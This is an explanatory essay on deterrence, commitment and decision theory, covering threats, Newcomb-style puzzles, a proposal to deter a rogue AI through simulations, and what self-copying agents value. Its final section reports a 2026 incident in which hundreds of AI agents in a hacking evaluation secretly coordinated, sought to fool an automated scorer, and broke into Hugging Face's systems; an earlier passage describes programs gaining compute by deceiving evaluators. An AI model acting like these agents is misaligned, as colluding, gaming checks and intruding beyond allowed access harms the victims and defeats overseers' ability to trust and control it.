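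Gauthier's own view shifted. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with two farmers who would both do better by harvesting together. One farmer's crops ripen first, and he is about to retire to Florida. If he always does what is best for him at the time, he won't return his neighbour's help. The neighbour can work this out, so both harvest alone. Gauthier concluded that a rational person should choose the best whole course of action and then keep to it.

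Threats fit this argument less well than promises. A farmer who returns his neighbour's help is still better off than if he had promised nothing, because he has already benefited from that help. A rule-maker that punishes after a failed threat ends at −12, worse than the −10 it would have had without the threat. Gauthier tried to justify such punishment as part of a general policy of carrying out threats. According to Finkelstein, he later gave this up because someone starting such a policy can't be sure it will ever benefit them.

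To read the councillors' disposition, the managers need to know, among other things, the councillors' views on this dispute, but they don't have to settle it themselves. Councillors who agree with Gauthier's 1984 argument will punish, while those who agree with Lewis will let the matter drop unless they have made themselves vengeful beforehand.

### Is it permissible?

Finkelstein mainly asks whether a failed threat can make a penalty morally permissible. Her leading example is a police officer who orders a fleeing suspect to stop. Killing a man merely to prevent his escape would be excessive. Yet American law allows an officer to threaten and use deadly force if he has good reason to think the suspect is a danger to others.

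Larry Alexander and Warren Quinn had each defended penalties of this kind by arguing that if a town may threaten wrongdoers with a penalty, it may build a machine that imposes the penalty automatically, and then it may also impose the penalty by hand. Alexander accepted that a town could therefore machine-gun trespassers on the courthouse lawn, as long as it had publicized the gun. Finkelstein rejected this, and also thought the machine avoids the hard part of the problem, because nobody has to decide to shoot after the threat has failed.

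Finkelstein proposed a stricter test. A threat that failed still gave its maker a better chance of success, just as a losing lottery ticket gave its owner a chance of winning. She counts that chance as the benefit and weighs it against everything the maker loses by carrying out the threat.

In her example, Abigail wants to stop Burt from applying for a job, so she threatens to tell his wife about their affair. Deterring him is worth $1,000 to her, and telling his wife would cost her $300. The threat lowers the chance that he applies from 80 to 60 per cent, so it is worth 0.2 × 1,000 = $200. The threat passes Gauthier's test because $200 is more than the expected cost of 0.6 × 300 = $180. It fails Finkelstein's test because $200 is less than the full $300 cost, which Abigail would bear if Burt applied.

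The two tests rarely give different results in the base game, where punishing lowers the rule-maker's payoff by only 2. One exception is a threat that reduces the chance of the act from 100 to 82 per cent, which has a benefit of 10 × 0.18 = 1.8. It passes Gauthier's test because the benefit exceeds the expected loss of 1.64, but fails Finkelstein's because the benefit is less than the full loss of 2. If punishing lowered the rule-maker's payoff by 20, no threat could pass Finkelstein's test, since preventing the act is worth at most 10. A threat could still pass Gauthier's test if it reduced the chance of the act to below a third. Finkelstein thinks this difference explains why many people find threats of nuclear retaliation irrational.

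A by-law that first appears in June has no deterrent benefit to weigh against the harm of closing the factory, so Finkelstein's test can't justify the penalty. If the managers could read the council's disposition in March, there was some deterrent benefit. But Finkelstein also values the warning because it lets the suspect choose to avoid being shot, and managers who must guess at the councillors' characters have had much less warning than managers who can read a by-law. She concedes that nobody can measure moral harm precisely, so her test doesn't set an exact threshold.

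### Choices that someone has already predicted

When the managers read the council's disposition, they predict a choice the council hasn't made yet. Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to a puzzle of this kind, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record puts $1,000 in an open box. It puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only the closed box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The player then takes either the closed box or both.

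One argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so together they hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone, whatever it contains. The opposing argument is that people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with a million dollars. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, they average $1,000,000*p*, while people who take both average $1,000,000(1 − *p*) + $1,000. Taking only the closed box does better on average once *p* is above 50.05 per cent.

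Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. A player who follows it takes both boxes, and a council that follows it leaves the factory open in June, because closing it can't change what the managers read in March. The same council might have made itself vengeful in January if it could and if the managers would have noticed, because that would have affected their decision.

Vladimir Nesov's 2009 thought experiment, counterfactual mugging, is closer to the council's position. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives $10,000 to a player who would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying now gains the player nothing, but before the toss, being someone who would pay had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

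A player with an updateless policy pays the $100. Wei Dai proposed in 2009 that an agent should choose its policy by how valuable the policy is before any observation, and follow it even when an observation shows that doing so will bring a loss. A council that reasons this way asks in June which disposition would have been best to have before the dumping. If that was a disposition to punish, the council closes the factory and accepts the loss of 2, just as the player accepts losing the money.

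Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, usually gives the same answer for a different reason. It treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. Suppose the managers decided in March by working through how the council reasons about polluters. If the same reasoning leads the council to leniency in June, it also led the managers to predict leniency in March. The prediction and the decision both depend on the same procedure, though the June decision doesn't cause the March prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies instead of single actions, and in this case it agrees with the updateless theory.

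Both theories recommend punishing only if the managers' prediction depended on how this council reasons. If the managers predicted leniency because most councils in the region are lenient, a different disposition in this council would not have changed their estimate, so punishing gains nothing.

William MacAskill objected to functional decision theory in 2019 with an example in which a player must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will kill her if she takes it, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it expected her to take the right box. Under functional decision theory, she should take the left box, because people who would take it nearly always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill thought this absurd, since she can see the bomb. Defenders of the theory reply that someone disposed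 to take the left box almost never faces this choice.

The council has less at stake, but it can also see that its disposition has failed. Whether it should punish anyway depends on the unsettled question of whether to judge a policy by its average results or an action by its results for someone who already knows which case she is in.

### How accurate the reading has to be

Suppose a rule-maker either always punishes or never does, and the agent correctly identifies which with probability *p*. The agent trusts its judgment, so it refrains if it expects punishment and acts if it doesn't.

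An agent misreads a punishing rule-maker with probability 1 − *p*. It then acts, and the rule-maker ends at −12. A lenient rule-maker ends at −10 whenever the agent reads it correctly. Their expected payoffs are

punishing: −12(1 − *p*)

lenient: −10*p*

The punishing disposition is better if 22*p* > 12, so *p* must be above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, a punishing rule-maker expects −1.2 and a lenient one −9.

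An agent that allows for its own mistakes won't always trust its reading of the rule-maker. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether the rule-maker punishes. After reading "punishes", it puts the chance of a penalty at *p*, and it refrains only if *p* is above two thirds. When *p* is between 55 and 67 per cent, a disposition to punish would benefit the rule-maker if the agent simply trusted its reading, but it fails against this more careful agent. The careful agent acts whatever it reads, so a punishing rule-maker gets −12 where a lenient one would get −10.

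The agent needs a more accurate reading if it starts out thinking that punishing rule-makers are rare.

| Agent's initial belief that the rule-maker punishes | Accuracy needed for a reading of "punishes" to deter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 1% | 99.5% |

If the agent initially thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rule-maker would punish, and it reads fewer than two thirds of rule-makers correctly, it refrains whichever disposition it reads. Even a lenient rule-maker then gets a payoff of 0, so the rule-maker doesn't need a disposition to punish.

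Some agents act without reading anyone, or don't mind the penalty. The punishing disposition is still better unless such agents make up more than about 80 per cent of the total, assuming the rest read the rule-maker with 90 per cent accuracy. Much of its advantage comes from the fact that punishing lowers the rule-maker's payoff by only 2. If it lowered the payoff by 20, the accuracy threshold for a trusting agent would rise from 55 to 75 per cent.

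These figures also assume that the rule-maker can't change its disposition without the agent noticing. A temper that has lasted thirty years is harder to drop than a by-law, but if the rule-maker could change its disposition unnoticed, and keeping it took any effort, Bagwell's problem with imperfectly observed rules would return.

### What the reading has to depend on

The managers' judgement of the councillors can deter them only if it accurately reflects whatever will later produce the penalty. If they correctly judge in March that the councillors are vengeful, but a regional court will decide what happens to the factory, they have learned nothing about what the court will do.

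An election can also break the connection. Suppose the managers start from even odds and conclude that the council would punish them, using a method that is right 90 per cent of the time. They then put the chance of losing the permit at 90 per cent if the same council sits in June. If there is more than about a 26 per cent chance that a lenient council replaces it first, the overall chance of a penalty falls below two thirds and they dump the solvent.

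Events caused by the dumping are different, because the council's reaction to them is part of the relevant disposition. Perhaps the councillors are calm in March, but thousands of dead fish wash up in May and anger them into passing the by-law. Their mood in March would have misled the managers, who needed to predict how the council would react to dead fish.

The managers' dumping of the solvent is evidence about what they read. Suppose the council was initially as likely to be lenient as punishing, and the managers read its disposition correctly 90 per cent of the time. They then dump nine times as often when the council is lenient as when it is punishing. An outsider who knows only that they dumped the solvent should therefore think it 90 per cent likely that the council was lenient in March.

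The by-law in June makes it more likely that the council was already disposed to punish in March, but the council may have changed its mind for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Suppose one in five lenient councils later turns punitive in this way. In 100 cases, with 50 punishing councils and 50 lenient ones, the managers misread 5 of the punishing councils and dump. They read 45 of the lenient councils correctly and dump, and 9 of those councils later turn punitive. Nine of the 14 penalties, or 64 per cent, therefore come from councils that had no disposition to punish in March. A June by-law is weak evidence that the managers could have read such a disposition before they dumped.

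The council also has to interpret the dumping. If it follows an updateless policy, a single failure is no reason to abandon the policy, because at 90 per cent accuracy the council should expect it to fail about one time in ten. A long run of failures would suggest that agents can't read the council's disposition, and that its estimate of the policy's value was wrong from the start. The council can follow the policy despite a bad outcome and still revise that estimate.

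### Nelson's proposal to deter a future AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a way to deter an agent that did not yet exist. He imagined that in 2040 people would create either a friendly AI or, by accident, a rogue one whose only goal is to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI would turn the whole earth into computer hardware to do this, killing everyone.

Nelson suggested that people publicly promise in advance that, if the friendly AI comes first, they will later ask it to run a copy of the rogue AI that could have existed. The copy would have the same goals and apparent surroundings, and would run up to the point where it decides whether to destroy humanity. If it chose to destroy humanity, they would switch it off before it could finish its calculation. Otherwise, they would let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure that it wasn't the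 copy.

Assume the AI wants to maximize its chance of completing the calculation, and write

- *s* for the probability it assigns to being a copy
- *b* for its chance of success in the real world if it destroys humanity
- *g* for its chance of success in the real world if it holds back
- *r* for its chance of success as a copy if it holds back

Destroying humanity is worth (1 − *s*)*b*, because a copy that does so gets nothing. Holding back is worth (1 − *s*)*g* + *sr*. The AI holds back if

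*s* / (1 − *s*) > (*b* − *g*) / *r*

If *b* is 0.99, *g* is 0.9 and *r* is 1, the AI holds back once it thinks there is more than about an 8 per cent chance that it is a copy. If people would probably interfere with its work, so that *g* is only 0.5, the threshold rises to 33 per cent. The promise therefore works best on an AI that has little to gain from destroying humanity.

The size of *s* depends on disputed questions about probability. Suppose the AI thinks there was a 10 per cent chance that the friendly AI would come first. If it weights each possible world by the number of copies in it, *s* is 10 per cent with one promised copy and 53 per cent with ten. On another way of counting, extra copies in the friendly world don't make that world more likely, so *s* stays at 10 per cent.

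To run the right copies, people would also have to guess which rogue AI might have existed, out of an enormous number of possibilities. Some critics conclude that any particular rogue AI should think it very unlikely that someone chose to simulate it. Others reply that the copy needn't match a real AI, as long as neither the copy nor the real AI can tell whether its world is real. On this view, the AI is as uncertain as the people running the copies about which worlds physics produces. Even if the copies convince the AI that it might be simulated, the promise affects it only if it cares what happens to it as a copy.

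Nelson's second version leaves the choice of promise until later. People promise in 2007 that if the friendly AI comes first, they will ask it around 2050 which promise would have been most effective, and then act as if they had made that one. They choose the specific promise after the act, but they commit to this procedure in 2007, and a clever rogue AI could work out what the friendly AI would choose. The council could do something similar by announcing in January that in June it will apply whichever by-law would have best protected the river. If it announced nothing, the managers would have had to infer from the council's character that it would do this.

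The people who would have to keep Nelson's promise are in the position of the player who has lost the coin toss. They live in a world where the friendly AI came first, so the rogue AI never threatened them. Running the copy takes resources and protects only people in a world that never came about. Causal decision theory gives them no reason to keep the promise unless something has bound them to it, whereas someone with an updateless policy would keep it. If the rogue AI thinks there is only an even chance that they will keep the promise, deterring it takes about twice as many copies. With *g* at 0.5, and counting by copies, the number needed rises from five to nine.

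One reply to Nelson is that the rogue AI, before looking at the outside world, could make itself unable to understand threats. Anyone who simulated it would find that the promise had no effect on it and would have no reason to continue. The counter-reply is that people might carry out the threat anyway, and an AI that expected this would have a reason not to modify itself.

With *s* at 20 per cent, *b* at 0.99, *g* at 0.9 and *r* at 1, the AI has a 92 per cent chance of success if it holds back. If it makes itself deaf to threats, its chance is 79 per cent if people carry them out anyway and 99 per cent if they give up on simulating deaf AIs. It should therefore make itself deaf only if it thinks they are more than about 65 per cent likely to give up. Whether they would give up depends on their disposition, which the AI would have to estimate without looking at the world.

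### Who commits first?

The reply to Nelson gives the agent a disposition of its own, and the agent can have one in the base game too. A defiant agent acts regardless of the rule-maker's disposition, while a responsive agent refrains if it reads that the rule-maker is disposed to punish. If each side reads the other perfectly, the payoffs are as follows, with the rule-maker's first.

| | Responsive agent | Defiant agent |
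|---|---|---|
| Punishing rule-maker | 0, 0 | −12, −2 |
| Lenient rule-maker | −10, 4 | −10, 4 |

A punishing rule-maker and a responsive agent are in equilibrium, and so are a lenient rule-maker and a defiant agent. These equilibria have the same payoffs as the two Nash equilibria of the original game. Subgame perfection eliminated one of those two, but it becomes possible again when dispositions are readable. Readability doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur.

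Online discussions of decision theory often use the example of a baron who threatens to reveal a countess's secret unless she pays, although revealing it would hurt him too. Some people think whoever commits first wins. The countess gains nothing by vowing never to pay if the baron is already bound when he makes his threat, but he has no reason to bind himself if he already knows of her vow.

Others object that "first" means little here. If someone's way of choosing already determines what she will do, she doesn't become committed at a particular moment, and she can act as if she had made the vow in advance. She wins as long as the baron can read her way of choosing before he decides what to do. But the baron can use the same argument and act as if he had bound himself before learning anything about her.

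Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). If committing earlier is an advantage, each side wants to commit as soon as possible, perhaps before it has thought much or learned anything about the other. Both may then commit to incompatible demands. In the base game, this means the agent defies and the rule-maker punishes, which is the worst outcome for both.

An agent can reduce this risk by defying only some of the time. If it defies a punishing rule-maker with probability *d*, the rule-maker expects −12*d* from punishing and −10 from leniency. The agent therefore has to defy more than five times in six to make a punishing disposition worse for the rule-maker than a lenient one. If the rule-maker's disposition is already fixed, defying that often gives the agent about −1.7 on average, compared with 0 for giving way.

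Some writers argue that a sufficiently clever agent would ignore any penalty whose only purpose is to influence it, because rule-makers who foresaw this would stop threatening. But clever rule-makers could be equally stubborn. The argument also doesn't distinguish the baron, who wants money he has no right to, from the council, which wants to keep solvent out of a river. To treat them differently, an agent needs a standard of fairness that the payoffs don't provide.

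One side's commitment can also depend on the other's. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letters and has irrevocably ordered an attack if they call for retaliation. A letter calling for retaliation would then cause the attack it was meant to deter. If Britain could commit first, it could announce that it will attack unless the enemy's letters rule out retaliation.

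Such commitments are practical for programs that run on a blockchain, where everyone can read them and nobody can change them. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They examined two published schemes for holding a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. One was resilient, but in the other a seller could deploy a program that forced the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods he had received and so lose his deposit.

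The base game isn't resilient, because a commitment by the rule-maker changes the result. If the agent commits first, it promises to act whatever rule the rule-maker adopts, so the rule-maker does best to adopt none. An agent that commits second gains nothing by committing, because its only move is the first in the game, and committing to that move amounts to making it. Landis and Schwartzbach found a fast way to test for resilience in two-player games where each side sees every earlier move, but showed that testing is generally intractable when there are more players or hidden moves.

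### Agents that predict each other

All of this assumes that the managers and the council can predict each other without circular reasoning. The managers' choice depends on what they expect the council to do, and the council's disposition may depend on what it expects the managers to do. If each tries to work out the other's reasoning in full, neither may ever finish.

Recent mathematical work addresses this for idealized AI systems. It builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that learns to act well in any environment it could compute. The original AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, while an agent in the newer framework also predicts its own actions and learns about itself as part of the world. Because it is uncertain what it will do, its own behaviour can teach it about other agents that run similar algorithms. The work shows that such agents can form consistent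 predictions of one another and cooperate in ways that the original AIXI agents cannot.

These results concern ideal agents with far more computing power than any real system could have. They make it more plausible that two parties could read each other's dispositions accurately, but accurate readings don't determine which of the base game's two equilibria occurs. The council predicts its factory correctly in both, whether it expects defiance and lets the matter drop or expects obedience and is ready to punish.

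## Specify what a self-copying agent values

In the base game the penalty takes 6 from the agent, which assumes that there is only one agent and that it minds the loss. But a computer program can copy itself, and if one of three identical copies loses 6, it isn't obvious whether "the agent" has lost 6, 2 or nothing.

An agent's earlier choices don't determine what it values once it can copy itself. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes, which an observer infers from the agent's choices. A program that has always run alone may have chosen 4 over 0 and 0 over −2 a hundred times. But each of those outcomes contained only one copy of the program, so the ranking doesn't cover an outcome in which one copy gets 4 and another gets −2. Someone has to extend the ranking, and several extensions fit the earlier choices equally well.

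### Six ways to count copies

Suppose the agent in the base game is a program that can copy itself before anyone acts. Each program then gets 4 for acting without a penalty, −2 for acting with one, and 0 for holding back, as before. Let *n* be the number of programs, including the original, *u*<sub>1</sub> the original's payoff, and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> the payoff of program *i*.

| What counts | Formula for *U* | Example |
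|---|---|---|
| The original's outcome | *u*<sub>1</sub> | A program that protects the machine it started on |
| The sum over copies | *u*<sub>1</sub> + … + *u*<sub>*n*</sub> | A trading program that adds up every copy's profits |
| The average | (*u*<sub>1</sub> + … + *u*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n* | A program that aims for a high average score across its copies |
| The best copy's outcome | max(*u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>*n*</sub>) | A message that has to arrive only once |
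| The number of copies | *n* | A program that ranks outcomes by how many copies are running |
| A goal in the world | *G*(state of the world) | A program that wants a theorem proved, whoever proves it |

The next table applies all six to four outcomes. For the last column, the goal is for somebody to carry out the act, so *G* is 1 if anyone has done it and 0 otherwise.

| Outcome | Payoffs, original first | Original | Sum | Average | Best | Number | Goal |
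|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alone, acts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Three act, one penalty | −2, 4, 4 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Five act, four penalties | −2, −2, −2, −2, 4 | −2 | −4 | −0.8 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the first two rows the program is alone, and acting scores higher than not acting on five of the six functions. On the sixth, the number of copies, the two score the same unless the program can spend the 4 on machines to run more copies. In the lower rows, the functions rank the outcomes differently. An agent that sums prefers the outcome with three programs, one that averages prefers to act alone, and one that counts copies prefers five programs even though four of them receive a penalty.

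Ranking these four outcomes by what the best copy gets gives the same order as ranking them by whether the goal is fulfilled in the world. The two measures differ if a stranger carries out the act while every copy holds back, because the goal is then fulfilled but the best copy gets 0.

Summing payoffs across programs also makes the zero point of the payoff scale matter. Adding 10 to every payoff doesn't change a lone agent's choices, because the payoffs keep the same order. With the sum, the extra 10 counts once for each program. The total for the outcome with three programs rises from 6 to 36 and the total for the one with five rises from −4 to 46, so the outcome that ranked last now ranks first. Predicting what such an agent will do therefore requires knowing the payoff at which it is indifferent to a copy's existence, which can't be inferred from the choices it made while alone.

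Averaging avoids this problem but has the odd result that deleting a harmless copy can count as an improvement. If two copies get 4 each and a third gets 1, deleting the third raises the average from 3 to 4, even though the sum falls from 9 to 8. Population ethicists have long debated the same two formulas for people.

Some goals don't refer to the agent at all. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring imagine an agent that is a pattern of cells in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to simple rules. One utility function they suggest counts the live cells on the entire grid. An agent that maximized it might copy itself or let itself be overwritten, whichever left more cells alive.

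In another of their examples, the agent scores 1 as long as a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. This rule is clear enough with one heart, but if the agent copied itself, somebody would have to decide whether the second heart still counts after the first has gone. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework raises, and leave it open.

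### Which machine holds the agent's future

Specifying what a self-copying agent values is hard partly because the agent has to predict its own future when deciding whether to copy itself, and after copying, either of two programs could count as its future self. *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014) studies this problem with a "multi-slot" framework, in which a slot is a place where a program can run. The paper gives an idealized agent with unlimited computing power two decisions. In the first, the agent chooses whether to let a copy of itself start in a second slot. In the second, it makes the same choice knowing that one of the two will be deleted afterwards.

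Orseau found that an agent's decision depends on what it believes its future will be, and that this belief depends on how its value function is defined. For example, suppose the agent earns 1 an hour on its present machine and a copy would earn 3 an hour on a better one.

| What the agent counts | Stays alone | Copies itself | Copies itself, then loses the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its starting machine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
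| The sum over copies | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The average over copies | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An agent that counts only its starting machine has no reason to make the copy and would resist the deletion. An agent that sums over its running copies wants to keep both programs. An agent that averages over them is best off once only the copy on the better machine is left, and it would regard the whole procedure as moving to that machine. All three agents can run the same code, and they may have behaved identically until someone offered them the second machine.

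To an engineer, the third column is just a file transfer. The engineer can check that the files match, but that won't show whether the agent sees the transfer as travel or as death.

### One success is enough

Engineers sometimes have a good reason to count only the best copy. In a sparse wireless network, devices move in and out of range and a message may never reach its destination, so it helps to send several copies. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) treats each message as an agent that can duplicate itself, and uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, to work out how many copies to send and by which routes.

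Every copy uses up some of the network whether or not it arrives, so the costs add up. But a second copy that arrives adds nothing to the first, so only the best result counts as success. With *s*<sub>*i*</sub> for the success of copy *i* and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> for its cost, the value of the whole group is

*U* = max(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>) − (*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *c*<sub>*n*</sub>)

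Valuing only the best result changes which risks are worth taking. Wolfe and colleagues compared a steady option, with a mean result of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, with a noisy option, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 30. They drew 10,000 samples to estimate the expected best result.

| Who tries what | Expected best result |
|---|---|
| One copy, steady | 10 |
| One copy, noisy | 5 |
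| Two copies, both steady | 11 |
| Two copies, one of each | 20 |
| Two copies, both noisy | 22 |

The larger of two independent draws from the same bell curve is, on average, the mean plus about 0.56 standard deviations. That gives about 10.56 for two steady copies and 21.9 for two noisy ones, so the noisy option is better for a pair even though it is worse for a single program. The pair benefits from the noise because a bad result does no damage as long as the other copy does better.

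A safe option and a gamble can do better together than two gambles. In a second example, one option always yields 100 and the other varies widely around an average of 70. One copy of each scores 116, compared with 104 for two of the variable kind.

These figures leave out costs. If each copy costs *c*, two noisy copies are worth 22 − 2*c* and a single steady one is worth 10 − *c*, so the pair is better when *c* is below 12.

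Someone who watched only one noisy copy would conclude that the agent was reckless or didn't care about failing. Either conclusion would be wrong about the agent as a whole, which is maximizing the expected result of the pair. An observer therefore needs to know how many copies are running before inferring anything from the risks one of them takes.

In the base game, the formula also requires deciding what kind of loss a penalty is. Suppose three programs act and one draws a penalty. If the penalty is subtracted in full from the group's payoff, the group ends at 4 − 6 = −2. If it only spoils one of the three attempts, the best attempt is still worth 4.

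### Selfish and altruistic copies

In work published in 2011, Stuart Armstrong used bets to compare agents that care about their copies with agents that don't. Philosophers had been arguing about what probabilities an agent should assign when it doesn't know which of several copies it is. Armstrong proposed asking only what the agent should decide, an approach he called anthropic decision theory.

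Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one program runs. On tails, two identical programs run in identical surroundings, and neither can tell how the coin fell. Each program may buy a ticket for *x* dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The programs have the same code and the same information, so they all make the same choice.

If each program cares about the copies' total winnings, buying is worthwhile as long as

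½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) ≥ 0

so it will pay up to 67 cents. On tails there are two winning tickets, and both count.

If each cares about the average winnings, the two winning tickets count as one:

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) ≥ 0

and it will pay no more than 50 cents. A selfish program, which cares only about its own winnings, has the same limit if it chooses its policy before the toss, because on tails it will be only one of the two.

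An agent that pays 60 cents for the bet may care about its copies' total, or it may be selfish and think tails more likely than heads, so the price alone doesn't show which. A selfish agent will pay up to 67 cents for its own sake if it decides after it has started running and weights each possible world by the number of copies in it, because it will then think tails two-thirds likely. This weighting is one of the ways of counting that mattered for Nelson's proposal.

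An agent that counted the second copy twice, once in the probability and again in the winnings, would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket. At any price above 67 cents, its copies together lose money on average.

### What selection favours

Biology has its own version of the sum over copies. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton argued in 1964 that natural selection favours a gene for helping a relative if

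*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the relative is than an average member of the population to carry the same gene. Between full siblings it is usually one half, so giving up 4 offspring spreads the gene only if the sibling gains more than 8. Between clones it is 1, and any gain above 4 is enough. A loss to one clone and an equal gain to another cancel out, just as they do in the sum.

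Some aphids reproduce by cloning and live together in hollow growths on plants. In several of these species, young soldiers attack predators at great risk to themselves. In 2001 Patrick Abbot and colleagues reported that in one such species, individuals sometimes move into another clone's colony. These intruders did less to defend the colony and matured faster.

Even at a relatedness of 1, though, helping doesn't spread the gene if clones compete only with one another for a fixed amount of food, because an extra offspring for one means one fewer for another.

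Hamilton's rule describes which behaviour spreads. It doesn't require an animal to know who its relatives are or to want more of them. A soldier that attacks anything with an unfamiliar smell may serve its clone well. A virus has no goals, yet selection has made it very good at producing copies. Threatening to destroy those copies would not deter it, because it can't respond to a threat.

The same distinction applies to software. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their own successors while humans control the computers. A program's fitness is the computing power that humans allocate to its descendants, and its "utility" is what it is worth to humans. The programs have no preferences in the mathematics, and Harris considers it unhelpful to attribute intentions to them here. He treats the successor a program proposes as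 a mechanical result of its code.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2, while program B has a fitness of 3 and its descendants a fitness of 1. After one generation B's line is three times as large as A's. After three generations A's line has grown to 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 and keeps doubling, while B's stays at 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. Harris calls the long-run growth factor, here 2 for A and 1 for B, the lineage exponent. Selection favours the program whose successors do well, even if that program has no aim beyond its next task.

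In one of his theorems, every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on produces only exact copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, locked programs eventually make up almost the entire population. The proof requires only that these programs make copies, not that they value having them, though someone who looked at the population might conclude that they do.

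Fitness can also differ from what humans want. If a program gains computing power partly by deceiving the people who evaluate it, selection favours deception along with real ability. A program with 5 units of ability and 3 of deception then gains more computing power than an honest one with 7 units of ability.

Harris's model leaves out communication between programs, and its programs can't adjust their designs in response to how others behave, so it gives little evidence about whether copies would cooperate. It does show why observers can't infer a program's utility function from its success at spreading.

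### When each copy starts to care about itself

Copying can also change what an agent's preferences refer to, even if its code stays the same. If a program that aims to keep "this machine" running copies itself to a second machine, the phrase refers to a different machine in each copy. The copies' aims then conflict if there is power for only one machine.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) examine accidental copying. A program might transfer itself to another computer and fail to delete the original, or a broken connection might split one program into two. They define an agent's "locus of self" by where the information that determines its reward comes from. If all of that information is private to one running copy, the agent is self-interested. If all the copies calculate their reward from the same shared information, the locus is the whole type, meaning every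 program with that code. The locus can also be another agent, such as a particular master.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's theorem is that if a self-interested agent is cloned by mistake, neither clone can perfectly control the other. Both want the same scarce resource, each for itself, and neither has a better claim to be the original. They only sketch a proof, and the conclusion is modest, since two agents can cooperate without either controlling the other. Their definition is more useful, because it focuses on what the reward depends on rather than how similar the copies are.

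They add that a locus wide enough to include new copies would remove the conflict, but the program would then need a way to tell copies from impostors. The aphids that move into another clone's colony exploit a similar weakness in recognition.

In the base game, a plan can fail after copying. Suppose the act takes three programs and one of them will receive the penalty, so the payoffs are −2, 4 and 4. A selfish program that doesn't know which of the three it will be expects an average of 2. That is better than 0, so it agrees to the plan and copies itself. One copy then learns that it will receive the penalty. It can still drop out, which would leave all three with 0. If it now cares only about itself, it drops out, because 0 is better than −2.

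The copies are then in the rule-maker's position. The plan was worth making, but whoever has to carry out the painful part no longer has a reason to. The earlier remedies also apply here. The program could bind its copies before making them, or it could follow an updateless policy and carry out the plan because it was a good one beforehand. If every copy cares about the sum, no remedy is needed, because they all prefer 6 to 0.

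Brcic and Yampolskiy doubt the argument that copies will cooperate anyway because identical programs reach identical decisions. They note that it requires simple games and exactly the same conditions, and that human minds, though fairly similar compared with the range of possible minds, still fail to cooperate in this way. In the example, the conditions already differ by the time cooperation matters, because only one copy faces the penalty.

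The economist Robin Hanson has written about a future in which people run copies of human minds on computers. He expected copies to be most loyal to one another soon after they separate, and to become less loyal as their experiences diverge. On that view, the agent's utility function would depend on when it was last copied.

Designers can produce or prevent the shift by how they assign rewards. Wolfe and colleagues compare two training methods that give the group the same goal. In the first, every copy bears its own costs but only the most successful one receives the reward, so copies that share a task compete to complete it. In the second, each copy is rewarded for its own success during training, and the program uses the maximum across copies only to decide how many copies to make and where to send them. Each copy then learns to do the task as well as it can, regardless of what the others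 achieve.

### Evidence from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some of the agents had risked their own tasks to help the others, which looks like evidence that they valued the group's success above their own.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running the agents to test its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. OpenAI says two models were involved in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of it.

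METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

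Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to solve as intended. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had seen its flag too early. They called such an agent "poisoned". The group therefore looked for a general way to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face was part of that search.

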